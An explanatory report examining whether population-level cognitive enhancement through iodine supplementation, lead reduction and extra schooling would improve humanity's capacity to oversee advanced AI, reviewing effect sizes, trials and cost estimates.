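# Would population-level cognitive enhancement change humanity's ability to oversee advanced AI?

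## The question and the measures it needs

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises people's ability to learn, reason, remember or attend. It includes iodised salt and an extra year of school as well as drugs and gene editing. Enhancement is population-level when it reaches a large share of a country or of the world. Since at least 2009, some writers on the dangers of AI have proposed enhancement to help people keep control of AI systems. Others have answered that it might come too late to matter much, or would make matters worse.

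AI systems produce more work every year, and harder work, while the people who check it stay about as able as they were. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that half of the new code at Google came from AI systems by early 2026. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher around the clock if it has enough computers, but it can't copy the engineer who checks their results. One might therefore try to make such engineers better at checking. Since nobody knows which of today's children will do that job, this might mean slightly improving everyone's cognitive ability.

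### Oversight and the oversight gap

"Checking" is too vague to measure. Chan and colleagues, a team led from the AI policy research group GovAI, define oversight more precisely as the extent to which an actor understands a process and exercises informed control over it. Both conditions matter, since a manager who approves code without reading it lacks understanding, and an outside professor who spots the bug but cannot stop the release lacks control. The team writes about research and development inside AI companies, but its definition fits any AI system or project whose work somebody has to check.

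A pharmacy has all the parts. When a pharmacist reads a prescription, notices that the dose is ten times too high and phones the doctor, that is oversight. Her training, her hours, her assistant and the software that flags bad combinations of drugs make up her oversight capacity, the ability to achieve oversight. Oversight demand is how much checking the pharmacy needs, which depends on how many prescriptions come in, how complicated they are and how badly a mistake would hurt someone. The oversight gap is what remains:

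oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The last term is oversight *achieved*, which can fall short of the capacity for oversight. The pharmacist can't check prescriptions, despite her training, if the owner keeps her at the till all afternoon to save on wages. Chan and colleagues name cost and negligence as reasons why an organisation might leave capacity unused.

Some invented numbers illustrate the worry about AI. Suppose 300 prescriptions need a proper check on a given day and the pharmacist can check 200, leaving a gap of 100. If she becomes 5% faster without becoming careless, she checks 210 and the gap falls to 90, a useful gain. If the number of prescriptions doubles in the meantime, the gap grows to 390 despite her improvement. How much the same improvement helps therefore depends on how fast demand grows.

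For AI, Chan and colleagues list several ways automation could widen the gap. Automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do, all of which may need review, and they may make more errors. If progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes, because the next model could be a bigger jump over the last. Capacity could also shrink, because results may rest on mathematics that no reviewer knows, companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the close knowledge of a codebase that comes from writing it. But Chan and colleagues also list effects that would narrow the gap. Automation frees people's time for review, AI systems leave extensive logs that other AI systems can read, and continuously monitoring a machine doesn't raise the objections that monitoring an employee would.

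The paper proposes fourteen measures to help companies and governments find out which side wins, but does not predict the outcome. The measure closest to the reviewers' own ability is the number of AI researchers and the spread of their performance, with salaries or computing budgets as possible proxies. Enhancement would mainly affect the expertise component of oversight capacity, which hardly anyone proposes to measure directly.

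### IQ points and effect sizes

An IQ point is a unit on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average, of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. Test makers set the average and standard deviation by giving the test to a representative sample and rescaling the results. An IQ score therefore shows where a person ranks relative to others rather than how much intelligence they have, so someone who scores 120 is not 20% cleverer than someone who scores 100.

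Psychologists take the scores seriously because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to be good at completing number series and rotating shapes in their heads. General cognitive ability is what the tests measure in common. A person can improve on one test without improving in general ability. Someone who practises repeating strings of digits for months may learn to repeat very long ones but reason no better than before.

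Studies of enhancement use dozens of different tests, each with its own marks, so researchers put the results on a common footing with the standardised effect size:

effect size = (average of treated group − average of untreated group) ÷ standard deviation

If the treated group averages 32 marks on a memory test, the untreated group averages 30, and the standard deviation is 10 marks, the effect size is 0.2. Multiplying by 15 expresses this as 3 IQ points.

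| Standardised effect size | IQ points | Share of the untreated population that a formerly average person now outscores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 15 | 84% |
| 2 | 30 | 98% |

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. These labels suit a doctor deciding about one patient better than they suit whole populations, where an effect of 0.2, or 3 IQ points, is about what the industrial world used to gain in ten years. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives that figure for much of the twentieth century and adds that the rise, known as the Flynn effect, may be ending.

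Multiplying an effect size by 15 can mislead in at least four ways. First, the standard deviation in the formula usually comes from the people in the study, whose scores may vary less than the public's. Suppose a drug adds 3 IQ points to a group of university students whose scores have a standard deviation of 10. The effect size is 0.3, and multiplying it by 15 gives 4.5 points, 50% more than the students gained.

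Practice is a larger source of error. People score higher the second time they take a test, even without treatment. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for producing test questions by computer, cites pooled gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations for retaking the identical test, or about 6 IQ points. Taking a different version still adds 0.22 to 0.23, a little over 3 points, and if the new version differs only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as for the identical test. Some of the gain remains after several years. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* reports a finding by Scharfen and colleagues that scores on a wide range of tests rise until about the third sitting and then level off. A study that tests people before and after giving them a supplement could therefore show a gain of 6 points even if the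 supplement did nothing. An untreated group that takes the same tests on the same days solves this problem, because practice raises both groups' averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

The reason retesting raises scores is less settled. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* gives three possible causes from Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007): ability may really have risen, factors unrelated to ability may have less effect on the score, or people may have learned tricks that work on that kind of test. Only a real rise in ability would help someone review an AI system.

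The same doubt applies to treatments. A course that trains people on one kind of puzzle can produce a large effect size on that puzzle and no improvement elsewhere, yet the effect can still be converted to IQ points. The conversion also ignores how long an effect lasts. A stimulant that sharpens attention for an afternoon and a school reform whose effect is still present at age forty can both be reported as "3 IQ points", though their value for oversight is very different.

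### Where the idea came from

The idea that smarter people would handle dangerous technology better predates the current worry about AI. In a paper on cognitive enhancement, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg wrote that smarter people would more readily solve many of society's pressing problems. A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies later cited that passage as an example of an assumption people accept too easily. Bostrom also estimated that making all of the world's 10 million scientists 1% better would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists, a figure repeated in Hot Air's *The case for radically enhancing humanity* (2018). This estimate is hard to connect with the evidence on enhancement because IQ has no true zero, so "1% better" has no fixed value in IQ points.

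In June 2009, Roko brought the idea to LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI, in a post titled *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*. (An existential risk is a threat to the survival or the whole future of humanity.) That year's threads already contain much of the later dispute. One participant thought that if everybody became 1% smarter, nobody would notice in daily life, but the economy might grow by a few percent and governments might improve. Another replied that the worst accidents with new technology would probably come from moderately intelligent, well-meaning people, so more such people meant more risk. Some participants cited correlations between intelligence and sensible beliefs across countries, which drew the fair objection that these might do little more than separate rich countries from poor ones.

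In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), leaned towards the view that cognitive enhancement would speed up everything, including the development of dangerous AI. MIRI has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, but its position on enhancement has since changed. Its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the book's website, recommends halting AI development and then making some researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein.

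In this report, "strong amplification" usually means proposed increases of roughly 30 IQ points or more, mostly by genetic means. A modest programme, such as iodised salt, gives a few points to nearly everyone by methods already in use. Strong amplification would give ten times as much to some people, by methods that mostly do not exist yet. Judging by *SRG 4*, Bostrom's book made the same distinction. It said that measures such as better nutrition offer modest gains, whereas genetic technologies might one day produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Each proposal needs its own evidence, because showing that iodine works does not show that a team of genetically enhanced people could make AI safe, or the reverse.

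The dispute now has three main positions, with many views in between. The first is that enhancement would help. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) argues that making AI go well takes more new ideas than making it go badly, and that ideas come from brainpower. The second is that enhancement is strategically negligible because the gains would arrive after the years that matter. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly agrees. The commenter argues that a person enhanced at birth today needs 20 to 25 years to become a working researcher and that direct work on AI safety looks more tractable, so enhancement is a secondary strategy that deserves some money as a hedge. The third is that enhancement could do harm. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* describes the argument of the philosophers Ingmar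 Persson and Julian Savulescu that faster growth of knowledge brings closer the day when one malicious person could destroy everyone.

### From an intervention to a checked system

These positions disagree about different steps in a single chain. If a country replaces its lead water pipes, for example, the first step is that the replacement has to improve people's cognitive ability. The questions at this step are how large the gain is, whether it lasts, and whether it extends to general cognitive ability or only to a few test scores.

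The effect on oversight also depends on who gains. If the old lead pipes served poor districts, most of the benefit may go to children who would never have reviewed AI systems for a living, with or without lead exposure. The national average could then rise with almost no change among the few thousand people who do that work. Even if some of the children become reviewers, their gains improve reviewing only if they catch more errors than they otherwise would have. A few extra IQ points may or may not help them do that when the work under review is harder than anything on an IQ test. The rest of the children will vote, and some will sit in parliaments or run the agencies that regulate AI companies, so the assessment should also include any effect on public decisions.

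Timing is a bigger problem. A child who is three in 2026 turns 25 in 2048, and AI development will have continued in the meantime. When she does start work, she may take a job making AI systems more powerful, which would raise the demand for oversight and could cancel out whatever her former classmates add to capacity. The spending also has to be compared with alternatives, because the same money could train reviewers who are already adults, hire more of them, or pay for better monitoring tools. The new pipes might be well worth their price for the children's health and still be a slow, expensive way to get an AI system checked.

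## Gains from better nutrition and less lead

Iodine deficiency and lead exposure both harm the brain before a child starts school, and governments know how to reduce both. Programmes to do so are among the modest measures most likely to raise the cognitive ability of a large population, and in some places they have. But the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, got most of this gain during the twentieth century, and most of the remaining gain is in poorer countries.

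### How the damage happens

The thyroid gland uses iodine to make hormones that the growing brain needs. Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2013), in *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, explain that these hormones regulate how young nerve cells migrate, specialise and gain the fatty coating that speeds up signals. A fetus depends on its mother's hormones until its own thyroid starts working, about 18 to 20 weeks into the pregnancy. Her need for iodine rises by about 50% during pregnancy, according to *Maternal Iodine Status During Pregnancy and Child Neurodevelopment*, a review from May 2026, because she makes more hormone, loses more iodine through her kidneys and passes some to the fetus. If her diet doesn't meet that need, the fetal brain gets too little hormone while it has no other source. The worst outcome is cretinism, in which mental and motor development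 are severely delayed.

Iodine given later does much less good. *Interconnected Developmental Trajectories of the Brain, Gut, and Sleep in Early Life*, another 2026 review, cites evidence that damage from early deficiency is irreversible by the middle of pregnancy unless doctors promptly correct the mother's hormone shortage. In the studies that Bougma and colleagues pooled, iodine early in pregnancy had an effect size of 0.51 compared with no iodine, or nearly 8 IQ points. The effect size for iodine late in pregnancy was 0.17, or about 2.5 points, and none of the late comparisons was statistically significant. In one study from Ecuador, children whose mothers received iodine before conception averaged 83.7 on an intelligence test, against 71.7 for children whose mothers received it in mid-pregnancy. Some of that gap may have other causes, since women who reach a clinic early may live closer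 to it or have more schooling.

Giving iodine to schoolchildren has had mixed results. Trials in Indonesia and Bolivia found no significant advantage for the treated children, while trials in Albania and New Zealand found gains on about half of the subtests. *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* reports that the latter two trials both treated mildly deficient children aged 10 to 13 and improved their matrix reasoning (completing a visual pattern). Perhaps iodine helps the brain function day to day as well as grow, but nobody has shown that treatment at age ten makes up for a shortage before birth.

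Lead harms the brain by a different route. The body absorbs it because it resembles calcium, and it then interferes with the signals between nerve cells. Ericson and Brown (2025), in *Lead-attributable productivity losses in low- and middle-income countries*, add that it disrupts most of the body's enzyme systems and impairs the growth of the brain's grey matter. Small children crawl on dusty floors and put their fingers in their mouths, so they take in a lot of lead at an age when the brain is changing fast. Their blood lead typically peaks at two or three. Drugs can remove some of the lead, but by then the brain has already developed in its presence. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, note that the resulting deficits largely persist and in some cases worsen with age.

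### Severe iodine deficiency

The largest body of data on iodine comes from China. The meta-analysis *The effects of iodine on intelligence in children* (2005) pools 37 studies of 12,291 children under 16. Children in severely deficient areas scored 12.45 IQ points lower than children in areas with enough iodine. In deficient areas, children whose mothers received iodine during pregnancy scored 8.7 points higher than those whose mothers did not. On these figures, supplements recovered about 70% of the loss.

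Areas short of iodine may also be poorer or have worse schools. According to the meta-analysis, the groups were comparable socially, economically and educationally. Bougma and colleagues disagree, writing that the communities "no doubt differed on many dimensions". One result in the meta-analysis partly supports them. Children born more than three and a half years after a supplementation programme began scored 12 points higher on one kind of test, and 17.25 points higher on another, than children did before the programme. A programme can't restore more than the deficiency took away, so if the deficiency lowered scores by 12.45 points, something besides iodine probably produced part of the 17.25. Better schooling is a likely cause, as is the general rise in test scores over the twentieth century, because the children who had iodine were also born later.

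A randomised trial avoids the problem by assigning iodine to mothers at random. Bougma and colleagues found ten studies in which mothers or infants received iodine and the children were tested by the age of five, but only two were randomised. One took place in Peru, in an area where 83% of people had goitre, a swelling of the thyroid caused by lack of iodine. Children of women who had received iodised oil averaged 80 on a test of mental development, compared with 75 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other trial, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, the averages were 115 and 103.

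Neither trial would satisfy a strict reviewer today. The Peruvian researchers decided afterwards to test only the children whose mothers had received the oil before conception. The Congolese trial appears to have covered only about 60% of the pregnant women, because the rest did not give birth in the hospital. Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014) also explained in *Correction* that, in their review pooling the trials, they had failed to convert a standard error into a standard deviation, which inflated the Congolese effect size to 0.99. The correct figure is 0.56, a difference of 12 points divided by a standard deviation of about 21. The correction lowered the average effect size of the two randomised trials from 0.68 to 0.48.

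The eight non-randomised studies found a similar effect of 0.46, which is mildly reassuring, but those studies were weak. None reported measuring or adjusting for social and economic differences between the treated and untreated mothers. Half of the groups had 50 children or fewer, but a study needs about 85 per group to detect an effect of this size reliably. The team's best estimate from all ten studies is 0.50, or 7.5 IQ points.

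It is less certain how much of this lasts into adulthood. Many of the children were toddlers, and tests for toddlers, which involve tasks like putting pegs into holes, predict adult reasoning only loosely. Bougma and colleagues also mention a follow-up in which children whose mothers had received iodine in pregnancy performed no differently on a test of perceptual reasoning at ages 11 and 15 from children whose mothers had not. The Chinese studies, which included children up to 15, suggest a lasting benefit, but they are more open to confounding.

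Better evidence on adults comes from a natural experiment, a change that affects some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their ability. American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924, and it spread within a few years. The soil and water had plenty of iodine in some parts of the country and little in others, so the salt should have helped mainly children born in iodine-poor areas. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used this regional difference and military data to study the salt's effect on cognitive ability. Nationwide improvements, such as longer schooling, should have raised scores in both kinds of area, so comparing the two should remove their effect.

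Iodised salt appears to have raised people's earnings. In *When It Rains It Pours*, Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues compared people exposed to iodised salt before birth with slightly older people who were not, across states with high and low iodine deficiency. Income rose by 11%, mostly because young women did better. If something else improved iodine-poor states faster in the same years, this comparison would wrongly attribute its effect to iodine.

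Ericson and Brown value an IQ point at 1.4% of lifetime earnings, so an 11% rise in earnings would equal about 8 points, close to the 7.5 from the supplementation studies. But estimates of what a point is worth range from 0.5% to 2.5%, so the gain could be anywhere from 4 to 22 points. Women with enough iodine may also have earned more because they had more energy.

### Mild iodine deficiency

Severe iodine deficiency like that in the Peruvian trial has become much rarer as countries have begun iodising salt. A new programme would often reach women who are only mildly deficient, and the best trial in such women found no benefit.

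Gowachirapant, Jaiswal and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnant women on child neurodevelopment*, enrolled 832 pregnant women in Bangalore and Bangkok and randomly gave them either 200 micrograms of iodine a day or a placebo until they gave birth. The women took most of their tablets. When the children were five or six, the researchers tested the intelligence of 313 of them:

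| | Iodine group | Placebo group | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal IQ | 89.5 | 90.2 | −0.7 | −2.9 to 1.5 |
| Performance (non-verbal) IQ | 97.5 | 99.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 to 1.3 |

Both differences slightly favour the placebo, though either could easily be chance. The confidence intervals make a benefit of more than about 1.5 points unlikely, while the estimate for severe deficiency is 7.5 points.

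Part of the explanation is that the body can compensate for a small iodine shortage. According to Bougma and colleagues, in mild to moderate deficiency the thyroid captures more of the available iodine and the body shifts production towards the active form of thyroid hormone. These adjustments keep the active hormone near its normal level in most tissues, but they are not enough in severe deficiency. The brain is a partial exception because its hormone level appears to fall even in mild deficiency, so the physiology alone doesn't rule out some harm. An earlier Spanish study of mild deficiency reported a very large benefit. Children whose mothers took iodine from the first three months of pregnancy averaged 101.8, against 87.5 for those whose mothers started after the birth. But the study compared only 13 children with 19 and didn't assign their mothers at random, so a large randomised trial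 deserves far more weight.

The trial has weaknesses. Only 38% of the enrolled women had a child in the final IQ analysis. The women also joined at almost 11 weeks of pregnancy on average, so they went without the supplement for part of the period when the fetus depends on its mother's hormones. The NHS's *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnant women on child neurodevelopment*, a note on the trial, cites a commentary cautioning that the Indian women already had enough iodine, while the Thai women did not. If so, the Indian women had no deficiency for the supplement to correct. Other trials do not settle the matter. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy*, an overview of meta-analyses, describes one that found only two comparable trials measuring children's development, with inconclusive results. A small benefit for mildly deficient mothers remains possible, but there is no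 good reason to count on one.

### What a given amount of lead does

No researcher may give children lead at random, so the evidence comes from following children with different levels in their blood. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, combined seven such studies from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. They had data on 1,333 children from infancy to between five and ten years of age. Blood lead is usually given in micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL), or millionths of a gram in a tenth of a litre. A curve fitted the results better than a straight line:

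change in IQ = −2.70 × ln(new blood lead ÷ old blood lead)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula depends on the ratio between two levels, so a doubling from 5 to 10 µg/dL costs as much as a doubling from 15 to 30, a little under 2 IQ points. Each extra microgram therefore does most harm when there is little lead to begin with. Going from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL went with a loss of 3.9 points, going from 10 to 20 with a further 1.9, and going from 20 to 30 with another 1.1. (The journal published a correction in 2019, so these original figures may be slightly off.)

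Children with more lead in their blood also tend to live in poorer homes, which could itself lower their scores. Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for how stimulating the home was. Adding six more factors, including the mother's smoking and drinking during pregnancy, changed the estimate by less than 5%. Leaving out any one of the seven studies did not change it much either. The result is about as strong as observational evidence gets, though some confounding may remain because a score for the home can't capture everything about growing up poor.

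The curve is least certain at low lead levels, where most children in rich countries now are. Only 103 of the 1,333 children had never reached 7.5 µg/dL. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction*, a Belgian study that used the same curve, notes that a later re-analysis of the data confirmed the steeper effect at low levels. Even so, any estimate of the total damage depends on which level counts as clean, because a logarithmic curve has no natural starting point. For a child at 5 µg/dL, the formula gives a loss of 2.0 points compared with a child at 2.4 µg/dL and 4.3 points compared with a child at 1 µg/dL.

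### From hundreds of millions of points to a few per child

Estimates of the total damage run to astonishing numbers. In research for the World Bank, Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana calculated that lead cost the world's children under five 765 million IQ points in 2019. WYSO (2023), an American radio station, reported that this exceeded earlier estimates. Pure Earth's *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure* gives a breakdown: 729 million of the points were lost in low- and middle-income countries, an average of 5.9 per child. (Pure Earth campaigns against pollution, and its president advised on the research.)

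Dividing 729 million lost IQ points by 5.9 points per child gives about 124 million children, which is close to the number born in those countries in a single year and far fewer than all their children under five. The total therefore describes the loss to children born in one year, and a similar loss follows every year until exposure falls. The loss per child is 0.4 standard deviations, which is serious but sounds much less dramatic than the total of 765 million.

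Ericson and Brown estimated a much smaller loss. They combined 388 publications on blood lead, several times as many as earlier estimates had used, and calculated that a single year's cohort of five-year-olds in 121 poorer countries loses 403 million IQ points. That is about 3.3 points per child if the cohort is again about 124 million. The two teams' estimates of blood lead were similar in most regions, so Ericson and Brown attribute the difference mainly to the steeper curve that Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used to convert blood lead into lost IQ. An older estimate by Attina and Trasande, 407 million points, is close to Ericson and Brown's.

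None of these totals is based on good measurements. Ericson and Brown had nationally representative surveys for only two countries, China and Georgia. For 37 others they used studies that weren't designed to be nationally representative, and for the remaining 82 they estimated values from surrounding countries. The curves come mostly from children in richer places. An average loss of 3 to 6 points per child in poorer countries is a reasonable summary, though the lower end is somewhat better supported.

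The American total is just as large, but it comes from past exposure. McFarland and colleagues estimated the childhood exposure of Americans born since 1940, using national blood surveys that began in 1976 and records of how much leaded petrol the country had burned in earlier decades. They then applied the results of Lanphear and colleagues to estimate that the 318 million people alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 each. People born between 1966 and 1970, when petrol contained a lot of lead, lost an average of 5.9 points.

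Hardly anyone can regain those points, but the population's average deficit is shrinking. Almost everyone in that late-1960s generation had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as a small child, compared with 1.4% of children born between 2011 and 2015. McFarland and colleagues project that the average deficit will fall to about 2.0 points by 2030 as older Americans die and younger ones replace them. American companies and agencies will therefore get slightly more able staff over the coming decades without any new programme.

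### What further programmes could add

Reducing lead exposure is now the bigger opportunity. Vital Strategies' *The Toxic Truth*, a summary of a report by UNICEF and Pure Earth, estimates that up to 800 million children, about one in three worldwide, have at least 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood. No programme is likely to bring them all down to zero, but the end of leaded petrol suggests what is achievable. Ericson and Brown report that average blood lead fell by 30% to 48% within five years in countries that tracked it. By the formula above, another fall of that size would raise IQ by 1.0 to 1.8 points per child. It may be harder to achieve this time, because the lead now comes from many scattered sources, such as battery recycling, adulterated spices and pottery glazes.

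The World Bank's *A World Without Lead* concludes that many measures against lead bring high returns for a relatively modest investment. Ericson and Brown estimate that lead exposure costs each year's cohort of children $305 billion to $499 billion in future earnings, or about $2,500 to $4,000 per child. A programme that removed all exposure for less than that per child would pay for itself in earnings alone. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimate that lost IQ accounted for only 23% of the economic cost of lead, while adult deaths from heart disease accounted for 77%. A government could therefore justify removing lead without reference to AI.

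Iodising salt is cheap enough that the same is true wherever severe iodine deficiency persists. Most countries already iodise salt, which limits the further gain worldwide.

The change in a national average is the gain per affected person multiplied by the share of people affected. For example, if 5% of a country's children (an assumed figure, for illustration) would otherwise lose 7.5 points to severe iodine deficiency, preventing it raises the national average by about 0.4 points. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases. The first row on American lead assigns the whole loss to the 54% of people who had more than 5 µg/dL as children, and the last row uses Ericson and Brown's figure of 2.9 points lost at that level. All of these figures are averages and don't measure how many more very able people there would be.

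| Case | Gain per affected person (IQ points) | Share of people affected | Average gain for the population (IQ points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iodine in pregnancy, severe deficiency | 7.5 | 5% (assumed) | 0.4 |
| Iodine in pregnancy, mild deficiency | None found | Any | 0 |
| Past lead exposure of Americans alive in 2015 | 4.8 (lost, mostly for good) | 54% | 2.6 (lost) |
| Removing all lead exposure in poorer countries | 3.3 to 5.9 | All children | 3.3 to 5.9 |
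| Cutting blood lead by 30% to 48% in poorer countries | 1.0 to 1.8 | All children | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Removing lead for American children above 5 µg/dL, born 2011 to 2015 | About 3 | 1.4% | 0.04 |

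## Gains from schooling

An extra year of school raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points, and it works for children who have never been short of iodine. But rich countries already keep most young people in school until about 18, which leaves few years to add. Their schools could perhaps teach more in the same time, but many seem to be teaching less, judging by recent test results.

### Telling the effect of school from the effect of ability

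People with more schooling score higher on intelligence tests, but they might have scored higher anyway. Children who find lessons easy tend to stay in education, as do children whose parents can pay for it. The correlation between ability and schooling also depends on who gets a place, so it can change even if schools do as much for their pupils as before. In Norway the correlation between men's ability scores and their education has fallen steadily over the generations, according to *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*, while school reforms made it easier to get a long education.

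A randomised trial would settle the matter, but no government will send half its children home for a year. Researchers use three substitutes.

In September 1972 the United Kingdom raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16, which made some pupils stay who would otherwise have left. *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* treats this as a natural experiment, since parents could not have foreseen the change when they conceived the children it affected. The last pupils free to leave at 15 and the first who had to stay were otherwise much alike. If the second group later scores higher by more than the usual year-to-year trend, the extra year of schooling is the likely reason.

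Entry-age cut-offs allow a similar comparison among younger children. If children who turn five by 31 August start school that September, a child born in late August starts a year before one born in early September, though they are almost the same age. When both are nine, the August child has had an extra year of school. Researchers estimate how much a few months of age matter among children in the same school year, and subtract that from the gap across the cut-off.

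Researchers can also test people at 13 and again at 20, then compare those who had the same first score but spent different amounts of time in education. This is the weakest of the three methods, because a single test measures ability imperfectly. Suppose Anna and Ben both score 110 at 13, but Anna was ill that day and would usually score 115, while Ben guessed luckily and would usually score 105. Anna is more likely to go to university. If she outscores Ben by 10 points at 20, a researcher might credit university with a difference that already existed at 13. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* allows for this error, which reduces the estimated benefit of higher education.

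Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled studies of all three kinds in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* They had 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. Their averages differ by method:

| Method | What the extra year consists of | Gain per year (IQ points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry-age cut-offs | Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| School reforms | A longer period of basic schooling | 2.06 |
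| Repeated testing | A further year of higher education | 1.20 |

The methods behind the usual summary, "1 to 5 points a year", cover different stages of education, so the range is not simply uncertainty about a single number. Early schooling may raise scores more than later schooling, or the methods themselves may produce the difference. The averages alone cannot separate these explanations because each method is used for a different stage. Individual studies vary even more. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* gives a range of 1 to 10.8 points per year.

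Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also found that the gains persisted across the life span. The evidence for this comes mainly from reforms and repeated testing, because studies of entry-age cut-offs usually test children who are still at school. The cut-off estimate, the largest of the three, therefore has the least evidence of lasting gains.

The best-known reform study is from Norway, where the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Local areas made the change at different times, more or less at random. Christian Brinch and Taryn Ann Galloway (2012) used the scores of over 100,000 men who took the army's ability test at about 19. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling (recounted in Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015, *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*). That is well above the 2.06 average for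 reforms, though within the overall range.

Most Norwegian boys would have stayed in school past seven years without the reform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reform lengthened the average boy's schooling by 0.2 years and raised the average score by 0.7 points. Dividing 0.7 by 0.2 gives 3.5 points per year, assuming the whole rise came from boys who stayed because of the law. An estimate calculated this way describes only pupils who would otherwise have left early, few of whom would have gone on to review AI systems professionally. For people who would take a science degree anyway, the nearest figure is the 1.20 for higher education, which has the weakest evidence of the three.

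Genetic data give another estimate. Parents pass on their gene variants at random, so researchers can compare people who inherited more of the variants associated with longer schooling with people who inherited fewer. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses this method and finds a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, per year of schooling. It also finds an effect of similar size from intelligence to schooling. The estimate falls inside the same range, but it deserves less weight than those from the reforms because some of the variants may affect the brain directly and lengthen schooling only as a consequence.

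### Whether general ability improves

Ritchie, Bates and Deary tested whether schooling raises general cognitive ability or only the particular skills that tests use. They studied 1,091 people in Scotland who took an intelligence test at 11 and ten different mental tests at about 70. If schooling raised general ability, people with more schooling should have done better on all the tests, especially those that best reflect general ability. The researchers compared statistical models of both possibilities. In the model that fitted the data best, education improved particular skills directly rather than through general ability.

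The study covers one group of people born in one region in 1936, and it uses repeated testing, which has the weakness described above. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob later found gains in every broad category of ability they examined, from memory to reasoning. Both findings can be true because schools teach many things. A person who improves separately at vocabulary, arithmetic and spotting patterns will score higher on most tests without gaining any general ability that would carry over to a new kind of problem.

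*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes how schooling, whose main purpose is to teach specific knowledge and skills, could also improve thinking more broadly. Knowledge can supply better strategies for reasoning and remembering. School also demands more of working memory (holding several things in mind at once) than most alternatives, such as an early job or unemployment. If those demands strengthen general cognitive abilities, some of the benefit should extend to tasks that school doesn't teach, but nobody has yet shown convincingly how much.

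The distinction matters because AI systems are producing work that no school has prepared anyone to judge. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to train its successor, and the proposal contains a statistical error that every textbook covers and a kind of mistake that no human researcher has ever made. A reviewer with more schooling has a better chance of catching the statistical error, but she would need a gain in general ability, or luck, to do better on the new kind of mistake. If Ritchie, Bates and Deary are right, more schooling helps people check AI work mainly where that work resembles something people already teach.

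That could still be useful, since reviewers must also catch ordinary errors, which are common. But it means the content of the extra year matters more than its length. A year of statistics would probably help a future reviewer more than a year of general studies, even if both raised her IQ score equally.

### Why the yearly gains do not add up

The gain of 5.23 points a year can't simply be multiplied by the number of years spent in school. It applies to young children who start school a year earlier, and part of their lead is temporary because the September child in the earlier example goes on to complete just as many years as the August child. Over thirteen years of school, multiplying would give a gain of 68 points, so an average adult who had never gone to school would have an IQ of 32. Adults without any schooling run farms and shops all over the world, which nobody with an IQ that low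 in the ordinary sense could do.

Schooling raises a country's average IQ only when people get more of it than they otherwise would. If 10% of a rich country's pupils leave school a year early and a new law keeps them in, the national average rises by 0.2 points at 2.06 points per pupil, and by less than 0.4 even at the Norwegian estimate of 3.7. Sending another 10% of young people to university for four years would add about 0.5 points at 1.20 points per year. That figure is probably too high, because it uses the least reliable of the three estimates without discounting it and assumes that the fourth year adds as much as the first. Expanding university this way would also keep a tenth of each generation out of full-time work for four years.

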